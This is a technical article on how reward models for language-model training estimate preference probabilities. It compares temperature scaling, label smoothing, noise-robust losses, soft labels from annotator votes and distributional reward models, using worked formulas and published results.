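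The kind of label matters as much as the number of labels. One vote per pair from a randomly chosen annotator is enough, but majority votes inflate the margins here as they do in training. In the same example, fitting to majorities of three gives a T of 1.7 instead of 2.6, and more data would not correct this.

### Why a correction expires

A fitted temperature applies to one version of a reward model. In the earlier table of growing margins, the right temperature would be 1 at a margin of 1.39, 2.9 at a margin of 4 and 5.8 at a margin of 8. A developer who trains the model for longer has to fit the temperature again, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

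The correction also depends on the pairs used to fit it, and it can fail on new ones. Two recent papers show this in decision models, which choose among fixed options and attach a probability to each. In *ufakzeka-karar* (2026), a fitted temperature raised the calibration error on a set of unfamiliar customer support questions from 0.027 to 0.045. The paper says this is probably because the model was mildly overconfident on the validation data, so the temperature overcorrected questions on which the model had a different level of confidence. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) fitted a temperature for each type of question and found that these temperatures lowered one model's benchmark score from 66.6 to 64.6. The researchers then raised any temperature below 1 to 1, so that the correction could never make the model more confident. This cautious rule would prevent the correction that Peng and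 colleagues' reward model needed.

Optimization also creates response pairs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For the earlier model that adds 0.01 to the score for every extra word, T should be 1 when two responses differ by 50 words. If the policy learns to write 500 extra words and people care only about the first hundred, the margin is 5 when it should be 1, so T should be 5. A temperature fitted before the policy was trained would not reflect this change. A developer needs fresh human comparisons of the current policy's responses to detect it.

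## What does label smoothing do to the probabilities?

Label smoothing limits a reward model's margins during training. It needs no extra data, unlike temperature scaling, which uses extra human comparisons to correct the margins after training. The developer picks a small number ε, such as 0.05 or 0.1, and for every pair replaces a hard label of 1 with 1 − ε and a hard label of 0 with ε. Whether this makes the probabilities better or worse depends on why they were wrong.

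### Where the margin stops

If Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's, the smoothed loss on one comparison and its slope are

L(Δ) = −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ)

dL/dΔ = σ(Δ) − (1 − ε).

The slope of the loss is zero when σ(Δ) = 1 − ε. If the same response always wins a pair, the margin Δ therefore stops growing at log((1 − ε)/ε), whereas it would keep growing without smoothing. This limit is 2.94 for ε = 0.05 and 2.20 for ε = 0.1.

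Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, show that the same loss can take a simpler form:

L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) + εΔ.

The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and the second is a penalty of ε per unit of margin. With ε = 0.1, raising a margin from 2.2 to 4 lowers the first term by 0.09 but raises the second by 0.18.

The limit applies only to pairs in the training data. If A always beats B and B always beats C, smoothing with ε = 0.1 holds both margins at 2.20. But if the data has no comparison of A with C, the margin between them is 4.39, which implies a probability of 0.988 that A beats C.

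### Memorized labels and real preference rates

Suppose a share p of people prefer A to B, and the data has many judgments of the pair. The smoothed labels then average

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p,

and this is the probability that minimizes the loss. At ε = 0.1, a true rate of 0.80 becomes 0.74. A reward model that would have learned the right probability becomes underconfident.

Smoothing is more useful for a model that has memorized its labels. The earlier simplified model ranked every training pair correctly, agreed with people on 80% of new pairs and had the same margin on all of them. The table compares it with a model that learned the true rate of 0.80.

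| ε | Memorizing model predicts | Error | Well-fitted model predicts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Close to 1 | Almost 20 points too high | 0.80 | None |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 15 points too high | 0.77 | 3 points too low |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 10 points too high | 0.74 | 6 points too low |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | None | 0.68 | 12 points too low |

The best ε is the error rate on new pairs for the memorizing model and zero for the well-fitted model. Real reward models are probably somewhere in between. A developer needs held-out human comparisons to find out where, and could use the same comparisons to fit a temperature instead.

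A single temperature can't fully undo smoothing, because smoothing shrinks large margins by a bigger factor than small ones. At ε = 0.1, a pair that splits people 60–40 needs a T of 0.80 to restore the right probability, while a 99–1 pair needs 0.46. A developer who knows ε could convert each smoothed probability q back with (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). That works only if training reached the minimum of the loss, and, like isotonic regression, it generally doesn't leave each response with a single score.

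### Building errors into the likelihood

Another approach leaves the labels alone and changes the predicted probability. It assumes that annotators record the wrong choice with probability ε, so that

P(label favors A) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

The developer fits this formula to the hard labels, then uses σ(Δ) by itself as the preference probability. If 80% of people prefer A and 10% of choices are recorded wrongly, 74% of the labels favor A. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 74% when σ(Δ) is 80%, the true share of people who prefer A.

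Smoothing the same labels makes the answer worse. The errors have already pulled the observed rate toward 0.5, and smoothing pulls it further.

| People who prefer A | Ordinary training | Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Errors in the likelihood, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The two methods also respond differently to surprising labels. Suppose A's margin over B is 4 and a new label favors B. The ordinary loss then has a slope of 0.98 with respect to the margin, so training lowers the margin. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduces the slope to 0.88. Including label errors in the likelihood, with the same ε, reduces it to 0.12, because under that model most labels like this one are mistakes.

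However, the likelihood method recovers the true rate only if the assumed ε is correct. If annotators make no mistakes and the developer assumes 10%, the method estimates a true rate of 0.80 as 0.875, and any rate of 0.90 or more produces an infinite margin. The method also doesn't prevent memorization, since the margin on a pair with a single label still grows without limit.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the likelihood form, although later researchers have cited it as a source for label smoothing. People compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Half of random answers are right by luck, so the predicted probability is 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ), with ε = 0.05. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip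 is far better, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model mistakes disappear as the margin grows.

Christiano and colleagues dealt with overfitting separately from human error. They held out part of the data and tuned the regularization strength so that the loss on that part stayed 10% to 50% above the training loss. Separating the two is sensible because an assumption about human error doesn't indicate how much a network will memorize.

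The same two ideas exist for DPO. Conservative DPO applies the smoothed loss to DPO's margins. Noise-corrected DPO, also called robust DPO, uses

−log σ(Δ) − εΔ/(1 − 2ε).

If labels flip at random with probability ε, the average of this loss equals the ordinary loss on the correct labels, so its minimum is at the true preference rate. It has the same purpose as the likelihood method but uses a different formula. Its second term has the opposite sign from the smoothed loss's second term, so it rewards large margins. The loss has no lower bound on a memorized pair, so it is risky for a model that already overfits.

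### Flipping labels at random

Suppose a developer flips each hard label with probability ε before training. The loss on a comparison is then −log σ(Δ) with probability 1 − ε and −log σ(−Δ) with probability ε. Its expected value, −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ), is the smoothed loss.

Flipping labels and smoothing them still differ on a finite dataset. Flipping destroys information about which response won, and a network can memorize the flipped labels, while smoothing keeps the winner identifiable in every pair. An experiment with flipped labels is therefore a harsher test than smoothing with the same ε.

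Shen and colleagues ran such an experiment on four preference datasets, with four base models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, and 13 of the 16 combinations kept at least 90%. These percentages make the models look more robust than they are. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, keeping 95% of it means 66.5% accuracy, and keeping 78.9% means 55%. Random guessing, at 50% accuracy, would keep 71% of the peak.

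Flipping labels with probability ε moves the best-fitting probability from p to ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which is closer to 0.5. As long as ε is below 0.5, accuracy doesn't change, because the new probability is above 0.5 whenever p is.

Shen and colleagues reported that ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.086 for a model based on Llama 2 7B Chat and trained on UltraFeedback. They measured it on RewardBench, so it describes calibration against an answer key rather than human preferences. The original model was presumably overconfident on that benchmark, since moving its probabilities toward 0.5 helped. A temperature above 1 would have a similar effect without reducing accuracy, so this result doesn't make flipping labels a good remedy.

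### Smoothing in practice

Three other projects tried smoothing itself, but they reported accuracy or the behavior of the trained policy, not calibration.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) first looked for suspect labels. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each with the data in a different random order, and averaged the ten margins for every pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average favored the response labeled as rejected, even though they had trained on that label.

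In the main comparison, the researchers smoothed only those pairs and also added a loss term that used the average margins to measure how strong each preference was. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing, and it doesn't test using the same ε for all pairs. The ordinary reward model's accuracy on the original validation labels peaked at around 4,500 training steps and then declined, while the smoothed model's accuracy was more stable. Policy training without a KL penalty was also steadier with the smoothed model. GPT-4 judged the resulting policy clearly better on harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on helpful ones.

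Separate tests better fit the mathematics, which implies that smoothing mainly restrains large margins. Smoothing helped considerably on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, where the ordinary training loss quickly fell to almost zero, but had almost no effect on pairs with average margins near zero.

One of the paper's plots shows that after ordinary training, most win probabilities were close to 0 or 1, on validation pairs as well as training pairs. This is indirect evidence about calibration, but probabilities that extreme are very likely overconfident, because Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with the crowdworkers on this kind of data. Reversing the most suspect 10% of labels may have improved accuracy, but it made the probabilities reach the extremes sooner, after about 5,000 steps instead of 10,000.

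Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested smoothing on simulated control tasks, where the correct label is known. Their artificial teacher chose the behavior with the higher true reward, except in the 10% of labels that were wrong. They replaced each label y with 0.9y + 0.05, citing Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 formula applies the same numbers to the predicted probability instead of the label. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, the gains over five runs were marginal. They measured how well the agent walked, which depends only indirectly on the learned reward.

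That weak result isn't surprising, because with 10% errors, ordinary training should learn a probability of 0.90 for the better behavior, and smoothing lowers this to 0.86 without changing which behavior is preferred. The likelihood form would suit this teacher better, but it would need ε = 0.1. The value of 0.05 describes a person who answers at random 10% of the time and is therefore wrong only 5% of the time.

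The clearest gains are in *GRAM*. Its reward model is a language model that reads both responses and outputs A or B, and the margin is the gap between the raw scores of those two tokens. Before training on preferences, the model learns to write pairs of responses from unlabeled data. Wang, Gan and colleagues compared standard smoothing with their own version, which divides the target only between the A and B tokens. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for models with 3 billion parameters.

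| Model | No smoothing | Standard smoothing | GRAM's smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra pretraining | 78.8% | 79.0% | 80.2% |
| With the extra pretraining | 82.1% | 82.5% | 83.6% |

For a reward model with 8 billion parameters and no extra pretraining, standard label smoothing raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.0% to 80.7% but lowered it on another benchmark, HHH-Alignment, from 80.3% to 79.5%. Gains of a point or so are plausible if smoothing reduces overfitting, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the probabilities improved.

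The best ε also depended on the test data, with accuracy peaking at ε = 0.1 on RewardBench but at around 0.01 on data similar to the training data. Those values limit the margin on a training pair to 2.20 and 4.60 respectively, so the choice of benchmark for tuning ε could more than double that limit. This matters in GRAM because the model's reward is an average of its predicted probabilities.

### Disagreement isn't a constant error rate

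All of these formulas use one ε for every pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption suits preference data badly, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more inconsistent labels. The paper uses Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions, to estimate the noise in five public datasets. The last column shows what smoothing would do if a developer used each estimate as ε.

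| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged | Highest probability on a training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.44% | 0.99 |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% | 0.96 |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% | 0.94 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 38.97% | 0.61 |
| SHP (Reddit) | People | 47.77% | 0.52 |

Using the last two estimates this way would be a mistake, because a reward model trained on SHP would then assign a 52% probability to a response that everyone prefers. No single ε would suit a mixture of these datasets.

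A flagged label may be correct. The HH-RLHF estimate covers 321,600 samples, about twice the number of training comparisons in the dataset, which suggests that the program examined each response separately. A good response that lost to a better one would then look mislabeled. Using a vote of ten models, Wang, Zheng and colleagues questioned only about 25% of the pairs in the same dataset, so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

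People can disagree even when estimates of label error are low. Only 3.58% of HelpSteer's labels look suspicious, but annotators were divided on about a quarter of the pairs in its successor, HelpSteer2, mostly over style and interpretation. If 70% of people prefer response A and 30% prefer B, a developer who treats the votes for B as errors and reverses them raises the preference rate for A to 100%, and the reward model becomes overconfident.

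Some evidence suggests that smoothing moves the probabilities in the wrong direction when labels are wrong. Pan and colleagues flipped training labels in three datasets and measured the squared error of the predictions against clean test labels (the Brier score, for yes-or-no labels).

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
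| Estimated error rates in the likelihood | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Negative label smoothing | 0.073 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| Leaving out suspect samples | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Negative label smoothing pushes the targets away from 0.5, as the noise-corrected DPO loss effectively does, and it beat ordinary training on all three datasets. The best results came from Pan and colleagues' method, which ignores samples whose labels conflict with those of similar texts. But these models judged single responses as good or bad, and the Brier score also rewards better ranking, so the results are weak evidence about the calibration of win probabilities. Pan and colleagues also treated the original labels as the truth, so their experiment can't show what happens to legitimate minority preferences.

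A more basic limitation is that smoothing uses the same ε for every pair, even though people disagree more on some pairs than on others. In the earlier example, a model predicted 0.80 on every pair, while people chose its favored response 90% of the time on most pairs and 55% on contentious ones. Training the same model with ε = 0.1 would lower all its predictions to 0.74. Its overconfidence on the contentious pairs would shrink from 25 points to 19, but its underconfidence on the others would grow from 10 points to 16. Correcting both errors requires targets that differ from pair to pair.

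## Do annotators' split votes make better training targets?

When several annotators judge the same pair of responses, the share who chose each response can serve as the training target. Training on these soft labels usually gives less overconfident probabilities than training on majority labels. It is much less certain that soft labels work better than a fitted temperature.

### The vote share as a target

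If a share s of a pair's annotators prefer A to B, the soft-label loss is the label smoothing loss with s as that pair's own target:

L(Δ) = −s log σ(Δ) − (1 − s) log σ(−Δ)

As before, the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) equals the target, so the best margin is the log-odds of the vote share, log(s/(1 − s)). With four votes per pair, soft labels and majority labels compare as follows.

| Votes for A and B | Soft label | Best margin, soft label | Best margin, majority label |
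|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 1 | No limit | No limit |
| 3–1 | 0.75 | 1.10 | No limit |
| 2–2 | 0.50 | 0 | No majority |

A developer can get the same minimum by entering every vote as a separate example with a hard label. For a 3–1 vote, the total loss is −3 log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ), which is four times the soft-label loss. Multiplying a pair's loss by its number of votes doesn't move the minimum for that pair, but it gives pairs with more votes more influence. A pair with five votes counts 1.67 times as much as a pair with three, unless the developer divides each vote's loss by the number of votes on its pair.

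Zhang and colleagues therefore tested soft labels when they trained models on all votes, and those models still had large margins on divided pairs. A soft label corrects the target for one training pair, but to predict disagreement on a new pair, the model must also learn which features of the text divide people.

### Three votes out of three

A unanimous vote gives a soft label of 1, which still puts no limit on the reward margin. But three annotators can easily agree by chance even when the population is divided.

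Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, correct for this with a prior, an assumption about preference rates before anyone votes. For v₁ votes against v₂, their target is

(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c).

This has the same effect as adding c imaginary votes to each side. With c = 1, every preference rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely under the prior.

| Votes | Raw share | Target with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
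| 1–0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3–0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 14–9 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 101–9 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

If every pair has n votes, this correction is identical to label smoothing of the vote shares, with ε = c/(n + 2c). For three votes and c = 1, ε is 0.2. The correction therefore has the same drawback as smoothing for a model that generalizes well. On pairs where 90% of people prefer A, the corrected targets average only 0.74. A developer can choose c by minimizing log loss on held-out votes. The correction improves on ordinary smoothing when the number of votes varies, because it almost disappears for pairs with a hundred votes.

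Cho and colleagues tested their vote-based targets with DPO on SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments. They measured how often an automated judge preferred the trained model to the same model before preference training. On general prompts, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model won 33% of the time with ordinary DPO, 52% with constant smoothing at ε = 0.3 and 55% with the vote-based targets. Most of the gain therefore came from constant smoothing. For a smaller model, the vote-based targets beat ordinary DPO by about one point, which is within the margin of error. These win rates don't measure calibration. Reddit votes are also a poor measure of preference shares, since a user can upvote both comments or see only one of them.

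### A strong preference is not a widely shared one

Many annotation projects also ask how much better the chosen response is. These ratings don't measure how many annotators agree, so turning "slightly better" into a target of 0.75 and "much better" into 1 can give the wrong probability. If A and B differ only by a typo in B, everyone may find A slightly better, which makes the preference rate 100% rather than 75%. If A is blunt and B is gentle, 60% of people may much prefer A and 40% much prefer B. The preference rate for A is then only 60%, although every rating is strong.

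For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), the annotators who had rated HelpSteer2's responses one at a time also compared each pair on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", with no option for a tie. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A target computed from the difference in ratings would have been 0.5 for all those pairs and would have missed these preferences.

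The researchers then combined the three most similar judgments of each pair into one strength score. They dropped pairs on which those judgments were too far apart, as well as the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, so the judgments behind each remaining score all favor the same response. A score of 1 therefore means that these annotators agreed on the better response but preferred it only slightly, not that the vote was close.

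Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, say that graded ratings are valid targets if, for every pair, the numbers assigned to the ratings average to the share of the population that prefers A. The typo example violates this condition, because the targets average 0.75 when the true share is 1. The paper's remedy is to tell annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. This makes the label a probability, but annotators must then predict other people's choices. If they tend to overestimate how many people share their taste, averaging over more annotators won't remove the error.

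When the condition holds, finer labels have the same expected loss as hard labels but less noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. A hard label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.40. A finer label that is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 otherwise has the same average, but its standard deviation is 0.24.

Liu and colleagues tested this with simulated annotators, using a large reward model's probabilities as the true preference rates. Compared with hard labels, five-level labels raised RewardBench accuracy from 76.7% to 81.0% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The probabilities hardly changed, with log loss against the simulated rates falling from 0.574 to 0.571 for Llama and by even less for Gemma. This fits the theory, since the same probabilities fit both kinds of label best.

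A second experiment had a much larger effect on the probabilities. The researchers kept the number of training pairs fixed and varied the share of ties, which had a target of 0.5. Without ties, log loss was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma, although both models ranked more than 92% of test pairs correctly. Always predicting 0.5 would score 0.69, so these models must have been extremely overconfident on some pairs. Making a quarter of the training pairs ties reduced the losses to 0.33 and 0.60 and raised accuracy by about a percentage point. These results suggest that ties, which many projects discard, help prevent overly large margins.

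### Llama 2's margin term

An older way to use strength ratings was to demand a larger margin on pairs with a strong preference. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models of that name, describes a reward model trained with the loss

−log σ(Δ − m),

where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's and m is larger for "significantly better" than for "slightly better". With m = 1, the loss treats a margin of 2 as if it were 1.

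This changes the meaning of σ(Δ). The table gives the best-fitting win probability when a pair has many labels, all with the same m.

| Share of labels for A | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.997 |

With m above zero, σ(Δ) overstates the preference rate by an amount that depends on both the rate and m. A developer can't correct this by subtracting m again on a new pair, because nobody has rated the strength of preference for that pair. Meta's test results are consistent with this overstatement. Adding m improved accuracy on pairs where one response was clearly better, but it also pushed the scores toward two extremes, especially when m was larger.

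The margin term is now mostly of historical interest. Lambert notes that Meta removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements, and that training on strength ratings never became standard practice. When Wang and colleagues compared losses on a 70-billion-parameter model, the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5% on RewardBench. Multiplying each pair's loss by its strength score gave 92.7%.

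That multiplication is safer for the probabilities because it doesn't move a pair's minimum as long as all the pair's labels have the same strength. If the strengths differ, the model learns a weighted vote. Three annotators who slightly prefer A, with weight 1 each, would balance one who much prefers B, with weight 3, so the target would be 0.5 instead of 0.75.

### Response times and rankings of strength

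People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, so the time an annotator takes could indicate the preference's strength without extra annotation work. Raw times are hard to compare, though, because some annotators are slower and some texts are longer. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of the times within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator.

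Suppose a group has two comparisons. The annotator made the faster choice on a pair with margin Δ₁ and the slower choice on a pair with margin Δ₂, where each margin is the winner's score minus the loser's. Training maximizes

e^(Δ₁) / (e^(Δ₁) + e^(Δ₂) + 1) · e^(Δ₂) / (e^(Δ₂) + 1).

The second factor is σ(Δ₂), the usual Bradley–Terry probability. The first factor is large only when Δ₁ is well above both Δ₂ and zero. The model therefore learns which response won each comparison and which preference was stronger. If a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to σ(Δ).

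The method doesn't need a rule for converting seconds into probabilities. But σ(Δ) no longer has to match a preference rate, so a developer who wants probabilities would have to fit a correction afterward, such as temperature scaling. Combining the two could work well, because this training directly targets the order of the margins, which temperature scaling can't fix. On language data, however, Kaufmann and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration.

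On MultiPref, annotators' votes were the most informative of several signals of preference strength. Ranking pairs by how many annotators agreed raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Ranking by stated strength ("slightly" or "clearly" better) raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times didn't help, possibly because annotators also had to fill in categories and justifications, so the times include much more than the choice.

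### Soft labels against majority labels

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains the broadest direct comparison. It is mainly about a different kind of reward model, but its baselines include Bradley–Terry models trained on soft labels and on majority labels from the same four datasets. The table shows results for the 1-billion-parameter models on PPE-P, a test set of human preferences.

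| Training data | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, majority | Log loss, soft | Log loss, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 55.6% | 56.2% | 0.696 | 0.888 |
| HelpSteer2 | 57.3% | 57.4% | 0.679 | 0.678 |
| HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 59.0% | 0.883 | 1.002 |
| PersonalLLM | 57.5% | 58.5% | 0.759 | 1.232 |

Soft labels clearly lowered log loss on three datasets and made no difference on HelpSteer2. They didn't improve accuracy on any dataset, so the gain came from the size of the margins. Fang and colleagues confirm that the soft-label models had smaller margins.

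Even the soft-label models were overconfident, and three of the four did worse than a model that always predicts 0.5. On HelpSteer3, giving the favored response a probability of 0.59 on every pair would reduce the log loss to about 0.68, from 0.883 with soft labels and 1.002 with majority labels. So most of the available improvement on that dataset would come from shrinking the margins further, which temperature scaling can do.

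The results for larger models are also mixed. For 3-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref, majority labels were better on RewardBench (75.9% accuracy against 71.7%, with a lower Brier score), while soft labels were better on PPE-P. For 8-billion-parameter models trained on HelpSteer2, soft labels had the better Brier score on RewardBench but the worse one on PPE-P.

Some data choices may have weakened the comparison. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each side and then discarded every pair with a vote share of exactly 0.5. That removed the pairs for which soft labels differ most from hard ones. The "annotators" in PersonalLLM are ten reward models, so its soft labels measure disagreement among models, not people.

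Soft and majority labels worked about equally well when the researchers used the MultiPref models to pick the best of several responses. The choice of labels made a difference in reinforcement learning, where the policy trained against the majority-label model soon got worse, as measured by a separate, stronger reward model.

### Does it matter which pairs get the softer targets?

Soft labels shrink the margins on average, and they shrink them most on particular pairs. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, separated these two effects. They gave each of about 100,000 training pairs a target between 0.905 and 0.995, with an average of about 0.96, and distributed the same total amount of softening in three ways:

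- **Intact:** every pair keeps its own target.
- **Uniform:** every pair gets the average target for its data source.
- **Shuffled:** the targets keep their values but move to random pairs from the same source.

They also trained models on hard labels. With five loss functions and three random seeds, this made 60 reward models, all built on DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model. The table gives the averages under the Bradley–Terry loss. The last two columns use probabilities corrected with a temperature fitted to each model on separate pairs.

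| Targets | Average margin, relative to hard labels | Change in accuracy (points) | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1.00 | – | 0.5142 | 0.1723 |
| Uniform | 0.83 | −0.09 | 0.5152 | 0.1728 |
| Intact | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.5135 | 0.1722 |
| Shuffled | 0.82 | +0.07 | 0.5145 | 0.1724 |

Intact targets kept the largest margins of the three soft versions under all five loss functions, and accuracy always stayed within one percentage point of that of the hard-label models. Runs with three new shuffles gave the same result.

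Part of the difference follows from the log-odds formula, which makes unequal softening shrink the margins less on average. Targets of 0.99 and 0.93 have best margins of 4.60 and 2.59, which average 3.59, while two targets of 0.96 each have a best margin of 3.18. But shuffled targets are just as unequal as intact ones, and they shrank the margins as much as uniform targets did. This is probably because the network can't predict a randomly assigned target from the text, so it learns something close to the average.

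Larger margins don't necessarily mean better probabilities, and a temperature of about 1.2 would shrink the hard-label model's margins as much as uniform targets did. When each model had its own temperature, the differences in log loss and Brier score almost vanished. Intact targets did slightly better than shuffled ones under every loss function, but all the confidence intervals included zero.

Soft targets also made scores less sensitive to edits such as added length, a more positive tone or different formatting. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, this too was mostly due to the scale of the scores. When Lin and colleagues rescaled the hard-label model to the same average margin, no soft version was clearly less sensitive than the rescaled model. But with APLOT, one of the other loss functions, uniform targets reduced sensitivity more than rescaling did.

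The experiment doesn't settle whether votes help, because its targets weren't votes. A simple statistical model predicted them from features of the text, and the researchers averaged its output with the hard label, giving the hard label 90% of the weight. The targets did contain information about difficulty. On the half of the test pairs that the statistical model found less clear, the hard-label reward model was right 57% of the time, compared with 90% on the other half. A calibrated target for the less clear half would be near 0.57, but the design didn't allow any target below 0.905. Real vote shares vary far more, so matching them to the right pairs could matter more than it did here. Most of the test labels also came from UltraFeedback, where an AI judged the responses, so the test couldn't show whether the probabilities matched how human annotators split.

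### More votes or more pairs?

Four votes on every pair cost about as much as single votes on four times as many pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large project to collect preference data, reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair. If one judgment costs $0.25, $10,000 buys 40,000 pairs with one vote each or 10,000 pairs with four.

For a reward model that generalizes well, it is probably better to collect one vote each on more pairs, because the model can learn preference rates from similar pairs and the larger dataset covers more topics and styles. Extra votes per pair are more valuable for a model that memorizes its targets, since the fraction of four votes favoring a response is a less noisy target than a single vote.

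None of the experiments above tested this trade-off by fixing the number of judgments and varying the votes per pair. The closest evidence is from Kaufmann and colleagues, whose agreement-based training matched ordinary training on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair had four annotations, so 70 pairs took 280 judgments, enough to label 280 pairs once each. The method therefore helps a developer who would collect four votes per pair anyway, but the result doesn't show that the extra votes are worth paying for.

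In the Skywork project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the initial data brought almost no improvement, while 290,000 carefully selected pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Those pairs were selected by checking labels, not by counting votes, so the result is stronger evidence for improving label quality than for adding annotators.

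A sensible compromise is to collect one vote per pair, from randomly assigned annotators, for most of the training data. Collecting several votes per pair for a held-out set then makes it possible to check calibration on pairs where annotators disagree. If a dataset already has several votes per pair, using all of them requires no extra annotation, and there is little reason to reduce them to a majority label.

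## Can a reward model separate disagreement from a small difference in quality?

A preference probability near 0.5 can mean that two responses are almost equally good or that people disagree about which is better. In a near-tie, every person might have a reward margin of 0.2 and pick A 55% of the time. In a divided pair, half the public might have a margin of 4 and pick A 98% of the time, while the other half has a margin of −2 and picks A 12% of the time. Overall, people would again pick A 55% of the time.

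A calibrated Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs a margin of about 0.2, which predicts the votes correctly but doesn't tell a developer which pair divides users. It hardly matters which response a user gets in the near-tie, but either response in the divided pair will disappoint about half the users, so asking a clarifying question might be better than choosing for them.

Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't help distinguish the two pairs, because the vote share is 55% for both, and any training target built from it is also 55%. Letting annotators declare a tie would help, because most would do so for the near-tie and few for the divided pair. Having the same people judge the pairs again would also help, because they would repeat their choice about 50% of the time on the near-tie and 88% on the divided pair.

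### Preferences that depend on something the model can't see

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgments but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average chance of winning (their Borda count), which can differ from the ranking by average benefit.

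Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users gain 1 unit from leaving it out and 20% gain 10 units from including it. Including the grant has the larger average benefit (2 units against 0.8) but wins only 20% of comparisons. Similarly, the average margin in the divided pair is 1, and if everyone had that margin, the win probability would be 0.73.

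The proposed remedy is a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without labels showing which goal each comparison was for. The learned distributions showed where the two goals conflicted. Penalizing responses with widely spread scores also made the model much less likely to favor answers produced by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

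### A mean and a variance for each response

The simplest such distribution is a normal one. The model outputs a mean r and a standard deviation s for each response, and the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

P = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A near-tie could have a difference in means of 0.05 and a combined standard deviation (the square root in the formula) of 0.4. A divided pair could have a difference of 0.5 and a combined standard deviation of 4. The ratio is 0.125 in both cases, so both probabilities are 0.55.

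The model can now represent the difference between the two pairs, but comparisons alone aren't enough to determine which description is right. Fang and colleagues show that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Adding the same constant to every mean also leaves them unchanged. A Bradley–Terry model's noise has a fixed size, so only adding a constant leaves its probabilities unchanged.

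The ambiguity is worse when all comparisons stay within a prompt, because the multiplier can then differ from prompt to prompt, so the standard deviations don't show which prompts divide people most. Even within one prompt, the data usually contain too few pairs. Three responses leave four unknowns after fixing the shift and the scale, but provide only three pairs. Matching the number of probabilities to the number of unknowns requires at least four responses, with many votes on all six pairs. Most preference datasets have two responses per prompt, so the learned variances depend heavily on how the network generalizes from other prompts.

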